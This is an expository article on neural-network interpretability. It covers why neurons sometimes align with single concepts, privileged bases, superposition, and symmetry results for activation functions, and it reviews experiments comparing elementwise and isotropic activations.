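# Why neurons in trained networks often line up with single concepts, and whether the neuron basis is special

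## Neurons, directions and what makes a basis privileged

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights learned in training, then usually passes each result through a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. The most familiar one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is a hidden unit that computes one weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and its activation is the output of the activation function for that sum.

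Researchers who look inside trained networks often find neurons that respond to one recognisable thing. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, many neurons in the early layers have an obvious function, such as detecting curves. A layer could instead represent "curve" as a pattern spread over all its neurons, and the weights of the next layer could still pick that pattern out. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed that single-concept neurons are common in some models but seem rare in large language models, and asked why. The answer matters for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, because researchers can study a network one neuron at a time if its concepts line up with single neurons, but otherwise have to find out how the concepts are represented first.

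### A layer with two neurons

If a layer has only two neurons, and a photograph of a dog on a lawn produces activations of 3 in the first and 1 in the second, the layer's activation vector is (3, 1), a point in a plane. The first neuron is the horizontal axis and the second is the vertical axis, and together they form the neuron basis. A layer with 10,000 neurons works the same way in 10,000 dimensions.

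A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. Suppose this layer has two features, fur and grass. Elhage and colleagues treat each feature i as a direction Wᵢ in activation space, so features with strengths x₁ and x₂ give the activation vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. If fur points along (1, 0) and grass along (0, 1), then the vector (3, 1) means fur at strength 3 and grass at strength 1, and each neuron represents one feature.

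Rotating everything by about 37 degrees, using the matrix O with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), changes the photograph's vector to (1.8, 2.6). Fur now points along (0.8, 0.6) and grass along (−0.6, 0.8), so each feature on its own changes both neurons' activations. The layer still holds the same information. All lengths and angles are unchanged, and a weighted sum recovers the fur value exactly, as 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.6 = 3. The rotation removes only the match between single neurons and single features.

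*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts with a network whose hidden layer can be rotated without changing the function the network computes. The network has two layers and no activation function, so f(x) = W₂W₁x and the hidden layer is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with OW₁, where O is a rotation matrix, rotates the hidden layer. Replacing W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ undoes the rotation, because the output W₂O⁻¹OW₁x simplifies to W₂W₁x.

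With the numbers above, let the second layer be the single row (1, 2). The original output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. After the rotation, the second layer becomes (−0.4, 2.2), and the output is still −0.4 × 1.8 + 2.2 × 2.6 = 5. The output stays the same for every input and every rotation. A hidden unit in such a network could therefore stand for fur, grass or any blend of the two without changing the network's output, so it has no fixed meaning.

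Elhage and colleagues use this kind of freedom to define a privileged basis. They imagine multiplying word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words in a language model) by a random invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by M⁻¹. This changes the embedding's coordinates but not what the model computes, so the embedding has no privileged basis. A layer has a privileged basis when something about the architecture makes the basis directions special. Their main example is an activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately and so generally prevents M⁻¹ from cancelling M. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis.

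A privileged basis may encourage features to line up with the axes, but it does not guarantee that they will. Asking whether features line up with the axes only makes sense if the basis is privileged. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned when every feature direction Wᵢ has a single nonzero entry, so (1, 0) qualifies but (0.8, 0.6) does not.

### Where the neurons are

A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 slides small filters across an image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the patch beneath it, and the network applies the activation function to each sum separately. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so a "curve neuron" here is a filter whose output is high wherever the right kind of curve appears.

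Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are less uniform. Each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers work on one token at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. The neurons are the units that apply the activation function.

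The residual stream has no activation function, and layers read from and write to it only through full matrices. As in the linear network, we can therefore rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that touches it without changing the function the model computes. LayerNorm, a common normalisation step, does depend slightly on the coordinates, but in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced it with a version that doesn't, and their models performed just as well. By the definition above, a coordinate of the residual stream is therefore not a neuron.

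The MLP neurons of recent language models are more complicated than a ReLU unit. Gated units have largely replaced ReLU and its smooth relative GELU, according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making language models cheaper to run, and the most popular version, SwiGLU, appears in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write out what one SwiGLU neuron adds to the residual stream x:

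Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The neuron has three weight vectors: w_gate, w_in and w_out. The input's dot product with w_gate passes through Swish, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to between about −0.28 and 0. Multiplying the result by the input's dot product with w_in, which can have either sign, gives the neuron's activation. The activation then scales the output vector w_out, which is fixed once training ends, so the neuron can only add or subtract scaled copies of w_out.

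Suppose the gate number is 2 and the second number is −3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts about 5.3 times its output vector. If the gate number is −1 instead, Swish gives about −0.27 and the activation is a weak +0.8. A gated neuron's activation can therefore be positive or negative, unlike a ReLU neuron's, which is always zero or positive. Some researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, and each may have its own function.

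Overlooking the signs can make a neuron appear meaningless. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" after two very different prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes the negative of its output vector.

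Gerstner and Schütze go further and separate all four combinations of the two numbers' signs. They studied a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector corresponds to the word "again". When both numbers were positive, they found no obvious pattern in the text. When both were negative, which also makes the activation positive, the strongest cases occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". The usual method of listing a neuron's largest positive activations would have found only the cases with no pattern.

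### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known one, in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on what one counts as a single concept. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to two unrelated subjects but contributes the same name for both, so it could be classed as either polysemantic or monosemantic.

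The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint traces of others. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, and Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that represent extra features in this way, with some interference.

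Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. The blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as a hypothesis about its cause. In the rotated fur-and-grass layer, both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to fur and to grass, but there is no superposition because the layer has only two features for its two neurons. Rotating the layer back gives each feature its own axis. If the layer had a third independent feature, no rotation could do this for all three.

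If superposition is common, researchers need a way to find the overlapping directions, and their main tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the activation vectors x of the first. It computes a list of numbers longer than x, f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), and rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec, where the b terms are learned offsets. It is trained to keep x̂ close to x and most entries of f at zero. The columns of W_dec form a dictionary of directions, and each input uses only a few of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions.

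### Three separate questions

"Is the neuron basis special?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another:

- Does the architecture single out the neuron axes?
- Do activations gather along those axes more than they would after a random rotation? (Statistical alignment.)
- Does each axis carry one recognisable concept? (Concept alignment.)

An untrained network can have privileged axes without its activations clustering around them. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on simple images. Bird swept a narrow cone from one privileged axis to another and measured the share of activation vectors inside it. The share peaked at the axes only after training, although the activation function that makes them privileged was there from the start.

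Activations can also gather perfectly on axes that mix concepts. If the two-neuron layer gives (3, 0) for a cat face, (3, 0) for the front of a car and (0, 3) for a dog, every vector lies exactly on an axis, but the first axis still means "cat or car". Bird therefore treats gathering across a whole dataset as only suggestive evidence that neurons carry single concepts. Showing that they do requires sorting the inputs by concept and checking whether each group has its own neuron.

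Features in a transformer's residual stream can align with particular coordinates even though the architecture gives no reason for it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied a transformer with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. A feature pointing in a random direction should have only about 1/√1280, or one thirty-sixth, of its size on each coordinate. Instead, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates that took extreme values. As a general test, they measured kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features were randomly oriented, the kurtosis across the coordinates of an activation vector would be 3, as it is for a Gaussian. The measured values were far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations. They called this a privileged basis too, although they suspected that the training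 procedure caused it. The phrase has since been used both when the architecture encourages features to align with the coordinates and when features are found to align with them. Calling a basis privileged in either sense doesn't explain what the extreme coordinates represent.

Neurons can also line up with concepts without the shape of the activation distribution showing it. Suppose fur and grass each have their own neuron, but their strengths vary independently, following the same bell curve. The activation vectors then form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so no test of the cloud's shape could find the axes, even though each axis carries one concept. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, who use kurtosis as their measure, acknowledge that a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that a basis is unprivileged, because the features themselves might be Gaussian. They doubt that this is common,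 since they expect many features to be sparse.

### The competing accounts

Explanations in the literature address different items on that list. Bird argues that the activation function singles out certain axes, which leads training to arrange activations around them. A second view is that when training penalises activity and large weights, using a separate neuron for each factor of the input can keep the penalty lowest. Others point to the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, and to chance differences in how a training run starts and proceeds.

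Researchers also disagree about how often neurons line up with single concepts. On the superposition view, concepts are directions, most neurons mix them, and a learned dictionary is a better place to look for them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field misread its main evidence for this view and that neurons are the network's own legible units. Tigges and colleagues, from the same company, Goodfire, make the technical case for Cammarata's position. By the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai had replied to that case in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), based on 23 open models.

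## The argument that the activation function singles out the neuron axes

In a network without an activation function, the second layer can undo any rotation of the hidden layer. With ReLU, it cannot undo most rotations, so the neuron axes are not interchangeable with the rotated directions and are special in at least that sense. Mathematicians can prove this, but they have not proved that the axes are meaningful.

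### A rotation that no later layer can undo

Suppose two neurons receive the weighted sums x = (x₁, x₂), and we rotate these sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU. The rotation matrix R has rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The next layer can compensate only if some invertible matrix B satisfies ReLU(Rx) = B ReLU(x) for every x, because multiplying by B⁻¹ would then restore the original activations. Three inputs are enough to rule this out:

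| x, which equals ReLU(x) here | Rx | ReLU(Rx) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

In each row, B would have to turn the first column into the last. Any matrix that does this for the first two rows must turn (1, 1) into the sum of their results, (0.71, 1.41), but the third row requires (0, 1.41). The two differ because ReLU discarded a −0.71 in the second row that would have cancelled the +0.71 in the first row.

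The next layer can compensate for some other changes. If we swap the two neurons, the next layer can swap its weights to match. If we double a neuron's weighted sum, ReLU doubles its activation, and the next layer can halve the corresponding weight. But the next layer can't compensate if we reverse the sign of a neuron's sum, since ReLU keeps 1 but turns −1 into zero.

### Which changes are harmless

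Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, collect the harmless changes into what they call the intertwiner group of an activation function σ. It contains every invertible matrix A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for all x.

Given such a pair, we can replace the first layer's weights W₁ with AW₁, its offsets b₁ with Ab₁, and the second layer's weights W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ without changing the function the network computes. With no activation function, any invertible A can be used.

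For almost any nonlinear σ the group is far smaller. Differentiating the i-th line of the equation with respect to xⱼ gives

σ′(aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ) aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ σ′(xⱼ).

The right-hand side depends only on xⱼ. If row i of A had two nonzero entries, aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ, changing xₖ would change the left-hand side but not the right-hand side, because the slope σ′ of a nonlinear function varies. So each row of A has at most one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, each row has exactly one, and these entries fall in different columns. A can therefore only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a number. The proof requires σ to have a slope everywhere except at finitely many points, as all the common activation functions do.

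It remains to find which multipliers a single neuron allows, meaning the numbers a for which σ(ax) = bσ(x) holds for every x:

| Activation function | Allowed multipliers | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Any positive number | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| tanh | 1 and −1 | Reordering and sign flips |
| GELU | 1 | Reordering |

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Both sides of tanh(az) = b tanh(z) must level off at the same heights, so b is 1 or −1, and comparing their slopes at zero gives a = b. GELU doesn't allow even the sign flip, a = b = −1. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and stretching the input changes the shape of that curve.

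The gated units in current language models take two numbers each, so this theorem does not cover them directly, but a similar check works. Suppose two SwiGLU neurons have gate numbers (10, 0) and second numbers (0, 1). Each product includes a zero, so the activations are (0, 0). If we rotate both pairs by 45 degrees, the gate numbers become (7.07, 7.07), the second numbers become (−0.71, 0.71), and the activations are about (−5, 5). No matrix can turn the original activations into these, because a matrix always maps a vector of zeros to zeros. Unlike with a ReLU neuron, reversing both w_in and w_out flips a gated neuron's activation but leaves its contribution to the residual stream unchanged, so which sign counts as positive is a convention.

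Many coordinates besides neurons can be reordered without changing a network's function. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) presents a program that finds sets of such coordinates by tracing the network's code. In the language model GPT-2 Small it finds 301 sets, of which only 12 are MLP layers. The others are the residual stream and the vectors inside the attention layers. But attention also has continuous symmetries. For example, its query and key vectors matter only through their dot product, so multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose doesn't change the function. Neurons are special because they can be reordered but not mixed by an arbitrary invertible matrix in this way.

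Godfrey and colleagues also tested the difference on small image classifiers. They applied either a random rotation or a random harmless change to the weighted sums of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The networks lost significantly more accuracy after a rotation. This confirms that a trained network depends on its axes, but a rotation could reduce accuracy just as much in a network whose neurons mix several concepts.

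### Recovering the axes

For ReLU, the group of harmless changes also determines the axes. A ray is a half-line that starts at the origin. Reordering the neurons swaps the n rays along the positive axes, and positive rescaling leaves each of them in place, so every harmless change maps this set onto itself. Godfrey and colleagues prove that any finite set of rays with this property contains only rays along the axes, in the positive or negative direction. If the set included the diagonal ray through (1, 1), for example, it would need infinitely many rays, because doubling the first neuron moves that ray to the one through (2, 1), tripling moves it to the one through (3, 1), and so on. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the theorem could justify studying single neurons, but only in layers with certain activation functions.

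The same reasoning doesn't work for tanh or GELU, whose symmetry groups contain no continuous rescaling. Swaps and sign flips preserve the four diagonal rays through (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) as well as the axes. Reordering preserves the pair of rays through (2, 1) and (1, 2). These layers' neurons are still distinguishable, because the activation function acts on each one separately, but the symmetry group alone gives no reason to prefer the axes to the diagonals. A tanh layer may push activations towards the diagonals, since large weighted sums such as (3, −3) become (0.995, −0.995).

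### When the function determines the neurons

The intertwiner group covers only changes in which a matrix acts on one layer and the next layer compensates. In *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*, the mathematician Héctor Sussmann (1992) considered tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons. He showed that if two such networks compute the same function, they have the same neurons, up to order and sign, however their weights are related. A neuron is redundant if its output weight is zero, its input never varies, or it duplicates another neuron up to sign. Redundant neurons must be excluded because, for example, two identical neurons with output weights 1 and 2 contribute the same output as two with weights of 1.5 each.

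ReLU networks reveal their neurons through the places where their output bends. Consider

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

Suppose a ReLU network with one input computes a function whose slope is 0 up to x = 1, 2 between x = 1 and x = 3, and 1 after that. Each bend marks the point where a neuron switches on, and the change in slope gives the size of its contribution. The function doesn't determine the neuron's scale, since 2 ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(2x − 2) are the same function. With several inputs, a first-layer neuron switches on along a flat boundary perpendicular to its weight vector. The boundaries of deeper neurons bend where they cross those of earlier ones, which helps to tell the layers apart.

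In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used these boundaries to recover the weights of deep networks from their outputs alone, up to reordering and rescaling. Their method needs the boundaries to cross one another in enough places, and it can't find a neuron that never switches on.

Under these conditions, a network's function determines its neurons, so they are not an arbitrary way of writing the function down. But the theorems apply even to neurons that people can't interpret, such as neurons that each respond to both fur and grass. The theorems also don't imply that two training runs will produce the same neurons, since the runs generally end with different functions.

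### An early version with a different conclusion

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked on the same issue in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) on neural and conceptual interpretations of networks. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) cites that chapter on quasilinear systems, his term for systems in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function.

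One can describe such a network by the activations of its units or by the strengths of patterns across many units, and switching between the two descriptions is a change of axes. In a linear network, the same kind of equation would govern both. When a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, the equations stay simple for units but become complicated for patterns. Smolensky held that exact and complete laws generally exist only for units, and that laws for patterns are approximate.

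Yet he proposed that each concept is a complex pattern of activity and that each unit takes part in many such patterns, rather than having roughly the meaning of a word. He argued that units that interact so simply could not handle complex tasks if each stood for a whole concept. His position is consistent, whether or not it is correct, because the units can be special for the network's computation without having recognisable meanings of their own.

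### Why a feature might move onto an axis

The usual reason to expect more than this is that ReLU can destroy information when features share a neuron. In the fur-and-grass layer after its 37-degree rotation, fur points along (0.8, 0.6) and grass along (−0.6, 0.8), so the first neuron's weighted sum is 0.8 × fur − 0.6 × grass. A photograph with fur at strength 1 and no grass gives a sum of 0.8. If the photograph also has grass at strength 3, the sum is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero, and the first neuron's evidence of fur is lost.

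The second neuron still receives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, so the layer's activation vector is (0, 3). The strength of the fur can't be recovered from this vector, because a photograph with grass at strength 3.75 and no fur gives weighted sums of −2.25 and 3, and so the same activations. Later layers therefore compute the same output for both photographs. If fur and grass each had their own neuron, the activations would be (1, 3) and (0, 3.75), and ReLU would leave both unchanged.

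Training should therefore have some reason to avoid the rotated arrangement whenever later layers need to know about the fur.

### What the argument still needs

The network can avoid the loss without moving its features onto the axes. If fur and grass always lie between 0 and 5, the first neuron's sum in the rotated layer never falls below −3. Adding an offset of 3 keeps the sum from going negative, and the next layer can subtract the offset. For the photograph with fur at 1 and grass at 3, the activations are (2, 3), and the next layer can recover the fur value exactly, as 0.8 × (2 − 3) + 0.6 × 3 = 1. The proof that no matrix B exists covers every possible x, but a network only has to handle the inputs it receives. If ReLU never cuts off a value on those inputs, it behaves like a linear function, and the next layer can undo any rotation.

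Even without offsets, features can share neurons without any loss of information if all their weights are positive. If fur points along (1, 0.5) and grass along (0.5, 1), both neurons respond to both features. The same photograph then gives (2.5, 3.5). ReLU leaves these positive values unchanged, so the next layer can recover the fur as (2.5 − 0.5 × 3.5) / 0.75 = 1.

The argument does hold if we also assume that no feature pushes any neuron's sum down and that the feature directions are perpendicular. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of terms that are all zero or positive, so it can be zero only if every term is zero. No neuron can therefore respond to both features. If there are as many features as neurons, each feature must have exactly one neuron to itself. The activation function alone guarantees neither condition. A penalty on activity and large weights might guarantee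 both, and such a penalty is the basis of the economical-coding view.

When a layer has more features than neurons, the features can't all have their own axes. Elhage and colleagues treat superposition as a force that pushes features away from the neuron axes, while the privileged basis pulls them towards those axes. ReLU can help superposition by setting negative sums to zero. If grass contributes −0.2 to a neuron that mainly represents fur, ReLU removes that interference when there is no fur in the picture. ReLU destroys information in the rotated layer but removes noise here, so whether it favours alignment depends on how many features there are and how often they occur together.

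The group also doesn't measure how strongly an activation function favours the axes. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. Godfrey and colleagues show that its group is the same as ReLU's for any slope other than 1. With a slope of 0.99, the mismatch in the 45-degree example shrinks from 0.71 to 0.007, but the group stays the same. There is some evidence that the axes don't matter much less in such a network. When Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, using only reordering and rescaling, the loss of accuracy was similar at the slopes they tried below 1. Experiments that change the activation function show more directly where features end up.

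Researchers have to assume something about how networks represent features. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) distinguishes three hypotheses: that neurons form a privileged basis for encoding information, that networks encode information in linear subspaces, and that the encoding may be nonlinear. Under the third, a concept may have no direction in activation space, in which case it cannot line up with a neuron axis even if the axes are special.

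The main missing premise is a reason for training to produce the aligned arrangement of features, when many other arrangements can give the same function on the data. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out regularisation (extra penalties often included in training) and any implicit biases of the training algorithm. These can favour one network over another that computes exactly the same function. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 2. Changing them to 4 and 1 leaves the function unchanged but raises the sum of squared weights from 8 to 17, so weight decay, a common penalty on that sum, favours the first version. To explain concept alignment, the argument needs a similar bias that gives networks with a separate neuron for each concept a lower penalty than the alternatives, or makes them easier to learn.

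## Experiments that change the activation function

The symmetry theorems don't predict where training will put a network's features. Researchers can investigate this by training networks that differ only in their activation function. Bird has tried both moving the function's axes and removing them. If the activation function causes alignment, activations should follow the axes in the first case and stop gathering along fixed axes in the second.

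### Moving the axes

Activation functions normally act along the neuron axes, so an ordinary network can't show whether activations gather there because of the function or because something else favours neurons. Bird separated the two possibilities by applying tanh along other perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ:

σ(x) = tanh(x · b₁) b₁ + … + tanh(x · bₙ) bₙ.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with b₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and b₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). For x = (3, 1), the dot products with b₁ and b₂ are 3 and −1, which tanh turns into 0.995 and −0.762. The output is 0.995b₁ − 0.762b₂, or about (1.25, −0.01). The function applies tanh along b₁ and b₂, whereas ordinary tanh acts on each neuron's value, so the original coordinates have no special role.

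Bird's rotating cone, the Spotlight Resonance Method, tests whether vectors gather around such directions. In the plane that contains b₁ and b₂, the share of the layer's vectors inside the cone at angle θ is

f(θ) = (number of vectors d with d̂ · R(θ)b₁ ≥ ε) / (total number of vectors).

Here d̂ is d rescaled to length 1, R(θ) is the rotation by θ in that plane, and ε sets the width of the cone. With ε = 0.9, the cone contains every vector within about 26 degrees of its centre. If vectors gather around b₁ and b₂, the share rises whenever the cone passes one of them or its opposite. Peaks halfway between these directions mean that the vectors gather away from them. In 24 dimensions, a uniformly random direction has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of falling inside the cone.

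The main experiment used an autoencoder for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 24 units in its middle layer. The activation function had 48 privileged vectors, one in each direction along its 24 axes. The share of images with activations near a given direction peaked at these vectors only after training. The peaks reached around 90% in some planes and stayed near zero in many others, so the activations gathered around only some of the axes. If 90% of all images have activations near one axis, that direction alone can't identify a particular digit.

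In a smaller network with 10 units and 20 privileged vectors, Bird repeated the sweep using random directions and then the neuron axes. Neither produced the regular peaks that appeared around the privileged vectors. The neuron axes gave one small peak, which Bird attributes to a chance overlap or a few stray vectors.

Bird measured the middle layer's vectors before applying tanh, when they were weighted sums rather than activations, so tanh can't have aligned them directly. Training must have changed the weights leading into the layer so that the sums already pointed along the function's axes.

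Bird also removed other influences that might favour particular axes. The networks used momentum gradient descent instead of Adam, a common optimiser that could favour the neuron axes. They had no regularisation or normalisation, and they reconstructed images instead of classifying them, since a classifier usually has one output unit for each class. These controls make the activation function the likely cause of the gathering. But the experiment can't show how much the activation function contributes when the other influences are present, as many are in large language models.

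The results were less consistent when the number of privileged vectors was not twice the number of units. With 24 units and 25 evenly spread vectors, activity gathered between the vectors in small networks but around them in larger ones. With four times as many vectors as units, it gathered around them in a 10-unit network and between them in a 24-unit network. The activation function affected the distribution of activity in all these cases, but its privileged vectors alone didn't predict where activity would gather.

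Bird looked for concepts by sorting images from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, by class. In a larger network, one privileged axis responded negatively to ships and aeroplanes and positively to frogs, horses and trucks, among others. Bird interprets this axis as separating land from sky and water. Another axis separated vehicles from pets. A third, which Bird tentatively links to eyes, also responded to cars, perhaps because of their headlights.

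This evidence is much weaker than the evidence of gathering. Bird chose the axes by hand and inferred their meanings from the classes that activated them, and some other axes showed no such pattern. But the chosen axes did not coincide with the network's units, so if they do carry concepts, this supports Bird's view that the neuron axes are special only because activation functions normally act along them.

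### Removing the axes

Moving the axes leaves open whether activity would have formed clusters anyway. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that has no axes at all:

- Elementwise tanh: f(x) = (tanh x₁, …, tanh xₙ)
- Isotropic tanh: f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x / ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x

| Input | Elementwise tanh | Isotropic tanh |
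|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0.995, 0) | (0.995, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (0.995, 0.762) | (0.945, 0.315) |
| (3, 3) | (0.995, 0.995) | (0.707, 0.707) |

The two functions agree on the axes. Elsewhere, isotropic tanh changes only a vector's length, while elementwise tanh can also change its direction. Isotropic tanh is rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The next layer can therefore undo any rotation, as in a linear network, even though the function is nonlinear.

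Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on CIFAR, keeping everything else the same. For every plane containing two neuron axes, Bird kept the vectors with more than 75% of their length in that plane, then overlaid the results in one picture to see where activity gathered. As before, the main measurements came from a layer whose output had not yet passed through any activation function.

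With elementwise tanh, activity in the 18-unit networks condensed into narrow rays during training. Most lay along the neuron axes or the diagonals between them, and a few lay at other angles. With isotropic tanh, activity stayed spread smoothly in all directions. Deeper isotropic networks formed some clusters, but these did not line up with the axes. Bird suspects they reflect the images or the task.

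The number of times a vector was close enough to a plane to appear in the picture rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 in the elementwise networks and stayed near 2,000 in the isotropic ones. The increase exaggerates how many images moved, because the same vector can be counted more than once. In an 18-unit layer, a vector on one axis appears in all 17 planes that contain that axis.

The method also misses some patterns. A vector that points equally along all 18 axes has only a third of its length in any one plane, so it never appears. Some elementwise networks produced nearly empty pictures. Bird infers that their activity lay along such diagonals, but the pictures can't confirm this. Random data can also produce faint clusters in the pictures, although these are much weaker than the rays in trained networks.

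Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU, using a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs. The isotropic version multiplies vectors shorter than 1 by 0.01 and subtracts 0.99 from the length of longer ones. Bird also tried two versions that treat positive and negative inputs alike, as tanh does. The table shows the usual pattern in the first layer Bird measured, although individual networks varied.

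| Activation function | Where activity gathered |
|---|---|
| Elementwise tanh | Rays along the axes, sometimes the diagonals |
| Isotropic tanh | Smoothly spread |
| Standard Leaky-ReLU | Two opposite rays along one diagonal, rarely the axes |
| Leaky-ReLU that treats both signs alike | Mostly along the axes |
| Isotropic Leaky-ReLU | Mostly smooth, with some clusters |

The standard Leaky-ReLU result is hard to reconcile with the view that activation functions explain single-concept neurons, because it suggests that a function that singles out the neuron axes can lead activity away from them. A vector on a diagonal activates several neurons equally, which is far from a code with one neuron per concept. Bird suggests that training may stretch activity along the diagonal so that some vectors fall in the region where all coordinates are positive. Leaky-ReLU leaves vectors unchanged only in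 this region, which contains one in 262,144 random directions in an 18-unit layer.

Bird attributes the difference between elementwise and isotropic functions to how training updates a layer. Let z be the layer's vector of weighted sums, and let g be the gradient of the network's error with respect to the layer's output. Elementwise tanh multiplies each coordinate of g by its own slope at z. At z = (2, 0) the slopes are 0.07 and 1, so if the two coordinates of g are equal, the second coordinate of z moves about 14 times as far as the first. Isotropic tanh also distorts the update, but it does so by rescaling the parts of g parallel and perpendicular to z, whatever the direction of z. The neuron axes therefore influence the update only in the elementwise case. This calculation covers one update to one layer, and it doesn't determine whether repeated updates lead to the axes or the diagonals.

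Forming rays did not generally help the autoencoders reconstruct images. When Bird rescaled the CIFAR pixels to a common mean and spread, isotropic tanh gave lower errors on unseen images at every width and depth tried. It also did better on rescaled MNIST in all but one configuration. Results without rescaling were mixed, and elementwise tanh did best in one 32-unit CIFAR network. Isotropic Leaky-ReLU beat the standard version in every CIFAR comparison.

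Bird treats these results as preliminary. They suggest that rays can be a side effect of the activation function, with no benefit to the task. But reconstruction favors preserving fine detail, whereas a classifier might benefit from discarding it.

The layers in this comparison had at most 32 units. Bird kept them small because isotropic activity spreads so thinly in wider layers that the pictures become hard to read. The study also didn't test whether the rays carried concepts, and relied on the earlier hand-picked examples to connect the two. It therefore provides evidence about statistical alignment in small autoencoders, and much less about concept alignment.

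### Networks whose units have no identity

If a network's activation function treats all directions alike, its hidden units are interchangeable with any rotated set of directions. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, makes practical use of this with a method that works for any activation function of the form f(x) = σ(‖x‖) x / ‖x‖, where σ is a nonlinear function of one number.

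Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, writes the middle weight matrix of a three-layer network as W₂ = RΛQᵀ. R and Q are rotations, possibly combined with reflections, and Λ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. Because f lets rotations pass through it,

W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x)) = W₃R f(Λ f(QᵀW₁x)).

We can merge R into the third layer's weights and Qᵀ into the first layer's, with similar changes to the layers' offsets. The network then computes the same function, but each unit in the first hidden layer connects to only one unit in the second. This makes it easy to find units that contribute little. Bird uses this form of the network to add units without changing the function and to remove weak ones with little effect on it.

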